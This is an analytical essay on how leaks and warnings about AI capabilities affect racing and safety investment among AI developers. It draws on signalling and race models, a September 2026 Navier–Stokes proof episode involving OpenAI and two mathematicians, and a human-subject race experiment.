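Before hearing anything, B gives A a 22% chance of being advanced and would expect to lose 1.4 by accelerating, so it keeps to its plan. A warning has two effects. It confirms the danger, which makes haste more costly, and it suggests that A is advanced, which makes haste more valuable. Once the danger is certain, B breaks even when its belief that A is advanced reaches the pursuit threshold, u:

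u = (c + h − vL) / (vH − vL) = (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6

B accelerates if its belief is above 60% and keeps to its plan if it is below. A more frightening hazard would raise the threshold. If h were 5 instead of 3, u would be 0.8, and a belief of 70% would no longer be enough to make B accelerate.

### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

A chooses which dangerous findings to publish. If it published all of them, B would put the probability that A was advanced at 0.7 after each one, and would always accelerate. A gains b from a warning, which includes any outside reward and the benefit of defenders reducing the risk of a shared accident. Reporting also lowers A's payoff, for example through the work of validating the evidence and removing details that attackers could use. The reduction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, and B can't see it.

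An advanced laboratory loses 3 if B pursues, while a less advanced one loses only 1, because the advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to lose. If b = 4 and B were certain to pursue, an advanced laboratory would warn only if its reporting cost were below 1, and a less advanced one if its cost were below 3. Advanced laboratories would then report a third as often as the others. After a warning, B would therefore see only a 44% chance that the laboratory was advanced, and would stop pursuing.

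If B never pursued, both kinds of laboratory would report whenever the cost was below 4. Warnings would again be a fair sample of dangerous findings, B's belief would be 70%, and B would want to accelerate. The only stable outcome lies between these cases, with B accelerating just often enough to keep its own belief at the threshold. Call that frequency x. An advanced laboratory reports if its cost is below 4 − 3x, and a less advanced one if its cost is below 4 − x, so x has to satisfy:

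0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6

The solution is x = 0.6061, so a voluntary warning triggers pursuit 60.61% of the time. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 18.18% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28.28% of the others. A laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 would report the same evidence of danger if it were behind but not if it were ahead.

Real companies don't set their research schedules at random, but Ding also works through a version in which B's cost of accelerating varies and A doesn't know it. Pursuit then rises smoothly with B's belief, because companies with spare chips and engineers accelerate on weaker evidence than those without. The 60.61% is best read as an illustration of partial pursuit rather than a forecast.

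Rewarding laboratories for warnings increases both warnings and pursuit. As the reward b rises towards 6.6, B's belief after a warning stays at 60%, but B's probability of accelerating climbs to 100%. Anyone who checked only whether the published warnings were accurate, or whether they came from equally advanced laboratories, would miss the faster race. The paper also finds that adding a confidential channel to defenders would reduce pursuit.

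If the benefit of warning is very small (b of 1 or less), another possible outcome is that no laboratory warns, because each expects B to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding shows that a stricter test of what B could reasonably believe rules out this outcome.

### Disclosures that nobody chose

The model covers voluntary warnings, with random publication as a benchmark. It doesn't cover accidental leaks, so applying it to them extends the paper. The extension is natural because a developer doesn't consider whether its rival will pursue before leaking something by accident. If advanced and less advanced laboratories are equally likely to leak a dangerous finding, the leak is like random publication. B's belief is then 70%, which is above the threshold, so B accelerates for certain. If A had volunteered the same evidence, B would have pursued only 60.61% of the time.

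A leak of something the developer had chosen to withhold is slightly stronger evidence still, because advanced laboratories withhold more. Under the voluntary policy with b = 4, these laboratories account for 72.7% of the dangerous findings that stay unpublished.

However, accidents may not be equally likely. Advanced laboratories might leak more because more employees and customers handle a finished model, or less because they spend more on security. The table compares these possibilities:

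| How a dangerous finding comes out | B's belief that A is advanced | B's response |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary warning, b = 4 | 60% | Accelerates 60.61% of the time |
| Random publication | 70% | Accelerates |
| Accidental leak of a withheld finding | 73% | Accelerates |
| Accidental leak, advanced laboratories twice as leaky | 82% | Accelerates |
| Accidental leak, advanced laboratories half as leaky | 54% | Keeps to its plan |

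The result changes when advanced laboratories leak less than about 64% as often as the others. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI developers, and the known cases are too few to estimate it. B would also infer less from any leak it suspected was staged. Frequent leaks would change voluntary warnings too, because a developer that expects its secrets to leak anyway has less to lose by publishing them.

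Real leaks often reveal progress directly, which makes them less like the leaks in the paper's model. The Mythos draft included claims about test scores, so competitors didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from a danger. If a leak proves both that A is advanced and that the danger is real, B gains 4 by accelerating. If it proves only that A is advanced, B still has to guess at the danger, and its expected gain is higher, about 5.1.

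A leak about progress alone can also trigger pursuit with less convincing evidence. With the paper's values, B would accelerate once it put the chance that A was advanced above 39%, compared with 60% when the danger is certain. B starts at 22%. A leak that is six times as likely to come from an advanced laboratory as from a less advanced one would raise B's estimate to 63%, and B would accelerate. If suspicion that the leak was staged reduced that ratio to two, B's estimate would reach only 36%, and it would keep to its plan.

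Accidental disclosure also removes the safeguard of letting the developer decide whether to disclose. In Ding's model, an accident in the industry harms both laboratories, so A has a reason to avoid setting off a dangerous race. Without outside rewards, A warns only when defenders would reduce its risk by more than a rival speeding up would add, and voluntary warnings always lower the overall chance of an accident. In the numerical example, defenders reduce that chance by 3 percentage points and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. A voluntary warning at b = 4 lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average, even though the example includes an outside reward. A leak with the same effect on defenders would raise the risk by 1 point, because the rival would be certain to speed up. If the leak alerted competitors but gave defenders too little detail to fix anything, the risk would rise by the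 full 4 points.

More openness can slow racing. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developers slow to a coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can get ahead. A single leak, by contrast, exposes only one developer's progress and leaves the others free to overtake it in secret.

### Leads too large to chase

The prediction reverses when B has no realistic chance of catching up. Ding notes that vH would then be smaller than vL, and news of A's progress would discourage B's investment. For example, suppose B gains 2 from accelerating if A is advanced and 8 if it is not, keep the basic cost at 3, and ignore the danger. Accelerating then brings B a net loss of 1 if A is advanced and a net gain of 5 if it is not, so B accelerates unless it is more than 83% sure that A is advanced. If B had planned to accelerate, a leak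 proving that A is advanced would make it cancel.

In this case, advanced developers would also have a reason to publicise their progress, because the news would drive competitors away. Announcements would come disproportionately from the strongest laboratories, so competitors would learn more about A's lead from a deliberate announcement than from an accidental leak of the same finding.

It isn't clear how often AI developers face a lead of this kind. In most patent races the winner takes nearly everything, but several AI companies sell competing models at the same time, so finishing second can still be profitable. A developer that can't build the strongest model may also compete on price or on a particular use. These are reasons to expect trailing AI developers to be less discouraged than the patent models predict.

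The strongest argument on the other side is that AI speeds up AI research. If a leader's internal model multiplies its researchers' productivity, as Anthropic's staff reported of Mythos, a small gap could widen before a follower can close it, though the follower's own internal models would offset some of this. Leaked code or a leaked working method is less likely to discourage a follower than a benchmark score showing the same lead, because it also helps the follower catch up.

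## The Navier–Stokes rumour of September 2026

Developers rarely explain why they started a project, so outsiders usually have to guess whether news about a rival influenced them. OpenAI gave its reason in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a post announcing that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The company said it started the work after hearing a rumour that two such problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about an Anthropic employee and a university professor, who had not solved either problem.

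The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, offering $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed within a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without friction.

### The sequence of events

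Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked together on blowup for about a year. They started from a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which uses an outside force to drive the fluid towards infinite speed. Mathematicians call a problem with such a force "forced" and one without it "unforced". According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, progress was slow until 15 August, when the pair proved that the forced Euler equations can blow up. They used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to help with the proof. By 22 August they had checked their work in Lean, a programming language that verifies every step of a proof.

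OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. When the company heard the rumour on 1 September, it set the model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The model ran as many agents that worked in parallel, used tools and sent each other messages. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem.

Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the unforced Euler equations and found a proof that solutions can blow up. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the Euler proof. A group of about 10,000 agents finished a proof of blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents were among the first to start, the concentrated push on Navier–Stokes lasted about 38 hours.

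| Date (2026) | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Prove blowup for forced Euler | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and launches its effort |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to OpenAI about the rumour | |
| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster learns of OpenAI's proof by phone | Finishes checking the proof in Lean |
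| 7 September | Publish three papers at 11:58 p.m., New York time | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof in the morning |
| 20 November | Unforced Euler and Navier–Stokes proofs are public | |

### How the rumour exaggerated

Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, reported that the pair had proved blowup for three sets of equations simpler than Navier–Stokes, one of which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought their method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair also said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. The rumour was therefore premature, though perhaps only by a short time.

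The rumour also credited the wrong party. People at OpenAI heard that Anthropic had made the breakthrough, but Buckmaster described the work as a personal collaboration, and he paid for his AI tools from his own research funds.

eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of public posts, includes an attempt to trace the story. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, first heard third-hand from an OpenAI employee that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem. Another contact at OpenAI then told Glazer that the number was two. None of the OpenAI staff who were spreading the story could trace it to anyone outside the company. Glazer later heard that in the original version, Anthropic's Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture "true". For Navier–Stokes that would presumably mean that smooth flows always stay smooth, which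 is the opposite of what OpenAI's agents found.

Glazer's account is also second-hand, but is a likely example of one source being mistaken for several. By the weekend, a prediction on the social network X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes had 3.4 million views. Its author later admitted to having no independent information.

Like the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, the rumour made a competitor overestimate its rival. OpenAI did not learn what the pair had really proved until 6 September, when its own proof was complete and verified, so the mistake lasted for the whole project. It did not harm OpenAI's result, because the problem happened to be solvable even though the rumour was false.

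### Millions of dollars within a day

OpenAI said it started its effort on the day it heard the rumour, and its other figures are consistent with this. Counting back 88 hours from any time on Saturday 5 September puts the start between 8 a.m. on Tuesday 1 September and 8 a.m. on Wednesday 2 September.

Across all the problems, the agents sent each other 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's released model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

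These are prices for customers. OpenAI's own costs may have been different, since it hasn't published what the internal model costs to run. OpenAI told reporters that it had used at least 1,000 times the computing power of some earlier mathematical efforts, which had cost about $2,000. From this, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, estimated the cost at about $2 million, and noted that other reports put it at $22.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project at OpenAI, told Quanta that it cost several million dollars.

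By nearly all of these estimates, OpenAI spent more than the $1 million prize, which it said it did not intend to claim. It gained a costly signal of its model's ability. OpenAI also used the announcement to reveal that it had an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so a rumour about another developer's hidden progress had led OpenAI to disclose its own.

OpenAI could react this quickly because it only had to give existing agents a new task. A company that had to hire a team of mathematicians would have needed months, and might have learned by then that the rumour was false. Willison compared the episode to computer security, where the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find it, because anyone can set agents to look. Cheap attempts lower the pursuit threshold. For example, a company that valued the result at $100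 million would break even on a $15 million attempt with a 15% chance of success.

### Whether OpenAI would have tried anyway

OpenAI wrote that it went after Navier–Stokes for two reasons, the rumours about Anthropic and the "step change" in its new model's performance. Kahn overstated this by writing that the company freely admitted it had done so only because of the rumours.

Even without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have tried a Millennium problem sooner or later. AI companies had been using famous open problems to show off their models since the beginning of the summer, and OpenAI had just trained a model with its best mathematics scores yet. The rumour also doesn't explain why OpenAI ended up concentrating on Navier–Stokes, which the company says it chose because its agents had unexpectedly solved the unforced Euler problem.

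But the timing is hard to explain without the rumour. The model had been in training for only four days and was still improving so fast that OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. A company following its own schedule could have waited for a more finished model. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the rumoured result, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI had little reason to invent this admission, because it made the company look as if it were chasing a competitor.

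The rumour therefore seems to have affected when OpenAI tried, and perhaps how much it spent, more than whether it would ever try. Events in November give a rough idea of how much time this saved. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had made heavy use of AI to prove blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, and that a version of the proof had been checked in Lean. With Matei Coiculescu, they had done the same for the Euler equations.

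Their proof would have settled the prize problem even if OpenAI had never attempted it, because the official wording allows the force to be zero. The proof became public 76 days after OpenAI's agents finished. By this measure, the rumour brought the solution forward by about 11 weeks. The figure could be larger, since the pair may have worked faster after OpenAI overtook them or learned something from its proof. It could also be smaller if OpenAI would have tried the problem in October anyway.

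Other researchers were also getting close. Within about three hours of the pair's September papers, a group including Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced a result on the unforced Euler equations that it had worked on for much of the year. Tao noted that the group still lacked a rigorous proof of stability, which might take enormous further effort.

By hurrying, OpenAI became the first to answer the prize question as written, but the pair it had overtaken, Alpöge and Buckmaster, published a stronger result in November. Most experts write the problem without the force, and Scientific American had suggested in September that some might see OpenAI's forced solution as a loophole. It was unclear then whether anyone could remove the force. Alpöge and Buckmaster did so with a different strategy. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby.

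### The cost to the pair

Alpöge and Buckmaster had meant to spend more time turning their AI-generated proofs into papers that other mathematicians could follow. Quanta reported that they felt they had to publish sooner after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for how the papers turned out and said one of the three "can only be described as AI slop". Tao, who had read the work and spoken to Buckmaster, also blamed outside events for the early release.

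To save time, the pair explained less but still checked their results. They published results that had been verified in Lean and held back their unverified work on the easier version of Navier–Stokes. An AI developer in a hurry might similarly keep the tests it would be embarrassed to have skipped and cut the slower work of understanding why a model behaves as it does. The models of pursuit in the previous section describe how a rival responds to a leak. Here the leak also hurried the people whose work had leaked, because the rival might overtake them.

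Haste doesn't explain all the poor writing. The first AI-generated proof, which Buckmaster called the most horrendous he had ever read, dates from August, before OpenAI heard the rumour. When Buckmaster and Alpöge published their unforced Navier–Stokes proof in November, Tao judged that it too needed more work to become a properly written paper. But their new Euler proof was readable, which suggests that extra time helped.

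An agreement to publish together might have reduced the pressure, but negotiations on 6 September broke down over credit. OpenAI said it had offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster said that Bubeck had twice asked for Alpöge's name to be removed from a paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He also said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career.

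Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory. According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, he later apologised for the wording of that question and said it had conveyed the opposite of what he meant. He also wrote that he could not consider Alpöge an independent academic, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had used Anthropic's models. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the two were first to solve the forced Euler problem, but it claims the Navier–Stokes solution for itself.

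In a post quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to trigger a huge AI effort targeting someone's project. That would make future leaks rarer, but it would also give outsiders less evidence for judging rumours.

### Whether the method leaked too

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned the pair's method as well as their progress. He knew of almost nobody else using a smooth outside force, so he saw a warning sign when OpenAI called its result "forced". He had also put drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. He stressed that he wasn't accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data.

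OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. However, it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identified data is user data with names and other identifying details removed, but it may still contain the mathematics.

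A day after the announcement, the company went further and told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Two months before 9 September is early July, so the statement covers the August breakthrough but not most of the slower work before it.

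The mathematical evidence is ambiguous too. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that Bubeck told a press briefing the internal model had solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's. The magazine also reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. Altman said the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputed. When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof, he thought it looked most like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published. The similarity could come from a leak, or from two teams independently taking the same next step.

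OpenAI's agents could have found the forced method without help from the pair. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their work, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official statement of the prize problem includes versions with a force, and OpenAI assigned those versions to some of its groups. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, took a middle position, writing that OpenAI had pursued a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work, but that it was unfair to suggest the company had trained on the pair's inputs. Bryan's post, as eChai Ventures reproduces it, gives no source for either claim.

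Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. Without one, the public evidence shows only that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI, not that their method did. The difference affects how far the case generalises. If OpenAI had only the rumour, a strong model can turn a vague and partly false report into a proof in 88 hours. If it also had the method, a rumour alone might be much less useful. If the method came from a customer's private sessions, that part of the episode would be closer to theft by a rival than to an accidental leak.

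### Release dates and safety spending

The case is good evidence of pursuit in one sense, because OpenAI added resources to a project after hearing about a competitor. It is no evidence that the rumour led OpenAI to release a product earlier. The internal model was still in training when OpenAI announced the proof, and the company did not connect the rumour to any release date. Managers may also be much more willing to spend a few million dollars on a mathematics problem than to start an expensive training run early or launch a model before it is ready.

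The effect on safety investment is just as uncertain. OpenAI wrote that it had kept the same strict safeguards as in all its evaluations of frontier models, including monitoring and isolation. It did not publish what those safeguards cost, or whether it would have tested the new model for longer without the rumour before running 10,000 agents on it at once. It also wrote in that post that keeping AI under human direction "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". To tell whether the rumour made OpenAI less careful, an investigator would need the company's evaluation plans from before 1 September and a record of any checks it then moved, shortened or dropped.

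## How knowing a rival's position affects safety investment

No developer has published records of how news of a rival affected its safety investment, so the best sources are two formal models and an experiment with human players. In both models, a developer is most tempted to cut corners on safety when it learns that a rival is close. The models differ on whether developers would be safer not knowing about each other's progress.

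### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that are trying to build the first very powerful AI. It has a single round and works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
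- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome.
- A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

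Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team could overtake a fully safe rival this way. If μ is 10, most teams could not, so they have less reason to drop precautions.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and let s be the safety level that the leader chooses. To overtake, the follower needs a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

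s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e.

For example, let e be 0.8 and the leader's capability be 0.9. In a close race, the follower's capability is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.4. The follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, and would expect a payoff of about 0.4 from winning compared with 0.1 from losing. To remove the follower's incentive to overtake it, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, where the follower would expect 0.025 whether it won or lost. The leader still wins, but the chance of a disaster is 87.5%.

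In a lopsided race, the follower's capability is only 0.3. The gap is now 0.6, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.75, and the chance of a disaster falls to 25%.

Both teams do badly in the close race. If the follower could credibly promise not to overtake, the leader would choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.125 to 1, and the follower's from 0.025 to 0.2.

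### Why more information can raise the average danger

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues showed that a team with capability c then chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. In the example, the leader chooses 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 in both races, because it can't tell which one it is in, so the chance of a disaster is 50% in each. If the teams learned each other's capabilities before choosing, that chance would rise to 87.5% in the close race and fall to 25% in the lopsided one.

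Which effect is larger on average depends on how often each kind of race occurs. In the model, every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues also considered a case in which teams don't even know their own capability. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
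|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The second row shows the paper's best-known result, that the danger grows as teams learn more. Teams are most careful when they know neither team's capability, because each has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut corners. If both capabilities are public, even a strong team will do so when its rival is close.

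When μ is large, two teams are rarely both weak, but they are more often close in capability. The risk falls roughly with the square of μ if capabilities are private, but only in proportion to μ if they are public, so public information is more dangerous than private information in the last row.

Only in the third row is public information safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that this can happen when enmity and μ are both low, although they wrote in the abstract simply that the danger increases with what teams know. Adding competitors makes public information more dangerous, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. With five teams, the 42% in the second row rises to 67%.

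### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In this race the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and kept the capabilities, safety levels, enmity and three information cases of the earlier model. A higher score now only makes victory more likely:

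P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is a state's score minus its rival's. The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Decisiveness tends to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb, and it then increased its spending enormously. The country had also entered the war by then,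 so greater certainty can't explain the whole increase.

Luck makes the biggest difference when rivals are evenly matched. Suppose two equal teams both have safety level s, and one of them cuts its level by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by md/4, and winning rather than losing is worth es. But there is an even chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it d/2 on average. The gain and the loss balance when:

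s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1

With e at 0.8, equal teams choose complete safety if m is 2.5 or less, a level of 0.5 if m is 5, and 0.25 if m is 10. In Armstrong's model they would take no precautions at all. Solving the model for the close and lopsided races described earlier gives these risks of disaster when both capabilities are public:

| Decisiveness (m) | Close race | Lopsided race |
|---|---|---|
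| 2 | 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 49% | 27% |
| 10 | 74% | 38% |
| No luck (Armstrong's model) | 87.5% | 25% |

At m = 2, skipping precautions gives so little advantage that rivals in a close race take no risks. The lopsided race is slightly dangerous because the follower skips a few precautions and sometimes wins. At m = 5 and above, the close race is far more dangerous than the lopsided one.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, which makes a disaster less likely, but rivals who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the average risk was higher with private capabilities when m was below about 6 and higher with public capabilities when m was above that. The exception was when m was close to zero, where no one took any risks, whatever they knew.

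Luck changes behaviour more quickly when developers know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public and luck plays no part, the trailing developer cuts its safety until the two scores are almost level. Adding even a little luck makes it much less certain that a further cut will decide the race, so both developers soon become more careful. When capabilities are private, the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck rarely changes who wins and behaviour changes more slowly.

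An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states that Armstrong's result "only holds under high decisiveness". This may still overstate how widely the result holds, because for the values used there, Armstrong's formulas give an average risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. At these values, public information adds the most danger when the race is highly decisive but luck still plays some part.

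Both models are probably too optimistic about AI because they assume that only the winner's safety level matters. A company in second place can also release a dangerous AI system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, the risk rose in all three information cases, because each side bore fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness and so took fewer precautions.

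In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also offered real-world evidence against the earlier model, noting that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities but continued to invest significantly in safety. This evidence is weak, because a laboratory can spend a lot on safety and still spend less than it would without close rivals.

### Whether the result depends on a cliff

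The 2018 essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* objects that races like the one Armstrong models are dangerous mainly because of a "cliff" in the payoffs. A team that is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting its safety by a tiny amount, so it always does. Its rival reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting. In reality, the less hasty team might still get lucky and finish first.

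The essay replaces the cliff with a smooth chance of winning, and derives a rule for when a developer should move resources from safety to capability. It should do so only if:

(relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if its rival wins)

Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. By testing less, it could raise its chance of winning to 55%, a relative increase of 10%, but its chance of safety would fall to 76%, a relative decrease of 5%. The ratio of the decrease to the increase is 0.5. The developer should cut its testing only if this ratio is smaller than the fraction of a safe win's value it would lose if an equally careful rival won safely instead. If the rival's safe win is worth 60% as much to the developer as its own, that fraction is 0.4 and it shouldn't cut its testing.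 If the rival's safe win is worth only 20% as much, the fraction is 0.8 and it should.

In the model with luck, Armstrong's cliff is the extreme case in which m has no limit, but the danger remains when m is large but finite. At m = 10, the close race still ends in disaster 74% of the time. The objection is right that Armstrong's result doesn't hold for races in general, though an exact tie-break isn't the only thing that can produce it.

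The essay also notes that uncertainty about a rival's capability smooths the cliff, much as luck does. Leaks reduce that uncertainty, so they may make the slope steeper for everyone who reads them.

A comment under the essay argues that if developers gain money and power each time their models improve, they have a reason to neglect safety long before anyone wins. This seems closer to AI companies' situation than a single prize, because they sell successive models. Both racing models describe a single contest, a limitation that *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out in Armstrong's. They therefore leave out agreements to slow down, which are harder to keep when progress is hidden (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

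### An experiment with human players

Neither model includes evidence of how people behave when they can see that they are ahead or behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. The others mostly ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

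Each player took the role of a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earned points in each round, worth two pence each:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

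The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points (£2), and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and this was the only rule that differed between the three versions of the game. The actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. In the 90% version, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60% chance of a setback.

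After each round, players saw both choices, their earnings, their accumulated risk and the state of the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were 56.4% and 55.8%, respectively, a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

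The 10% version was added later, after players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two versions (d = 0.34 and 0.32). One caption in the paper reverses the order, but the summary figures and effect sizes fit this reading. The difference might not come from the risk level. The 10% group played months after most of the others, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the risk level no longer had a statistically significant effect.

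The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the registered predictions failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a choice. In their most detailed model, if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 43% of the time. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048). When they left out players' first-round choices, the estimated fall in the odds was 21% and not significant (p = 0.113).

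The effect also seems to reverse in other situations. When both players had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that being a step ahead raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe again from 50% to about 55%. In a simpler regression that didn't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The title therefore claims more than the data support.

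The evidence is stronger that players copied each other. If a player had chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 84% to 90% higher than if both had chosen Safe. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The effect was significant in every regression that included it. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though the evidence for this was weaker.

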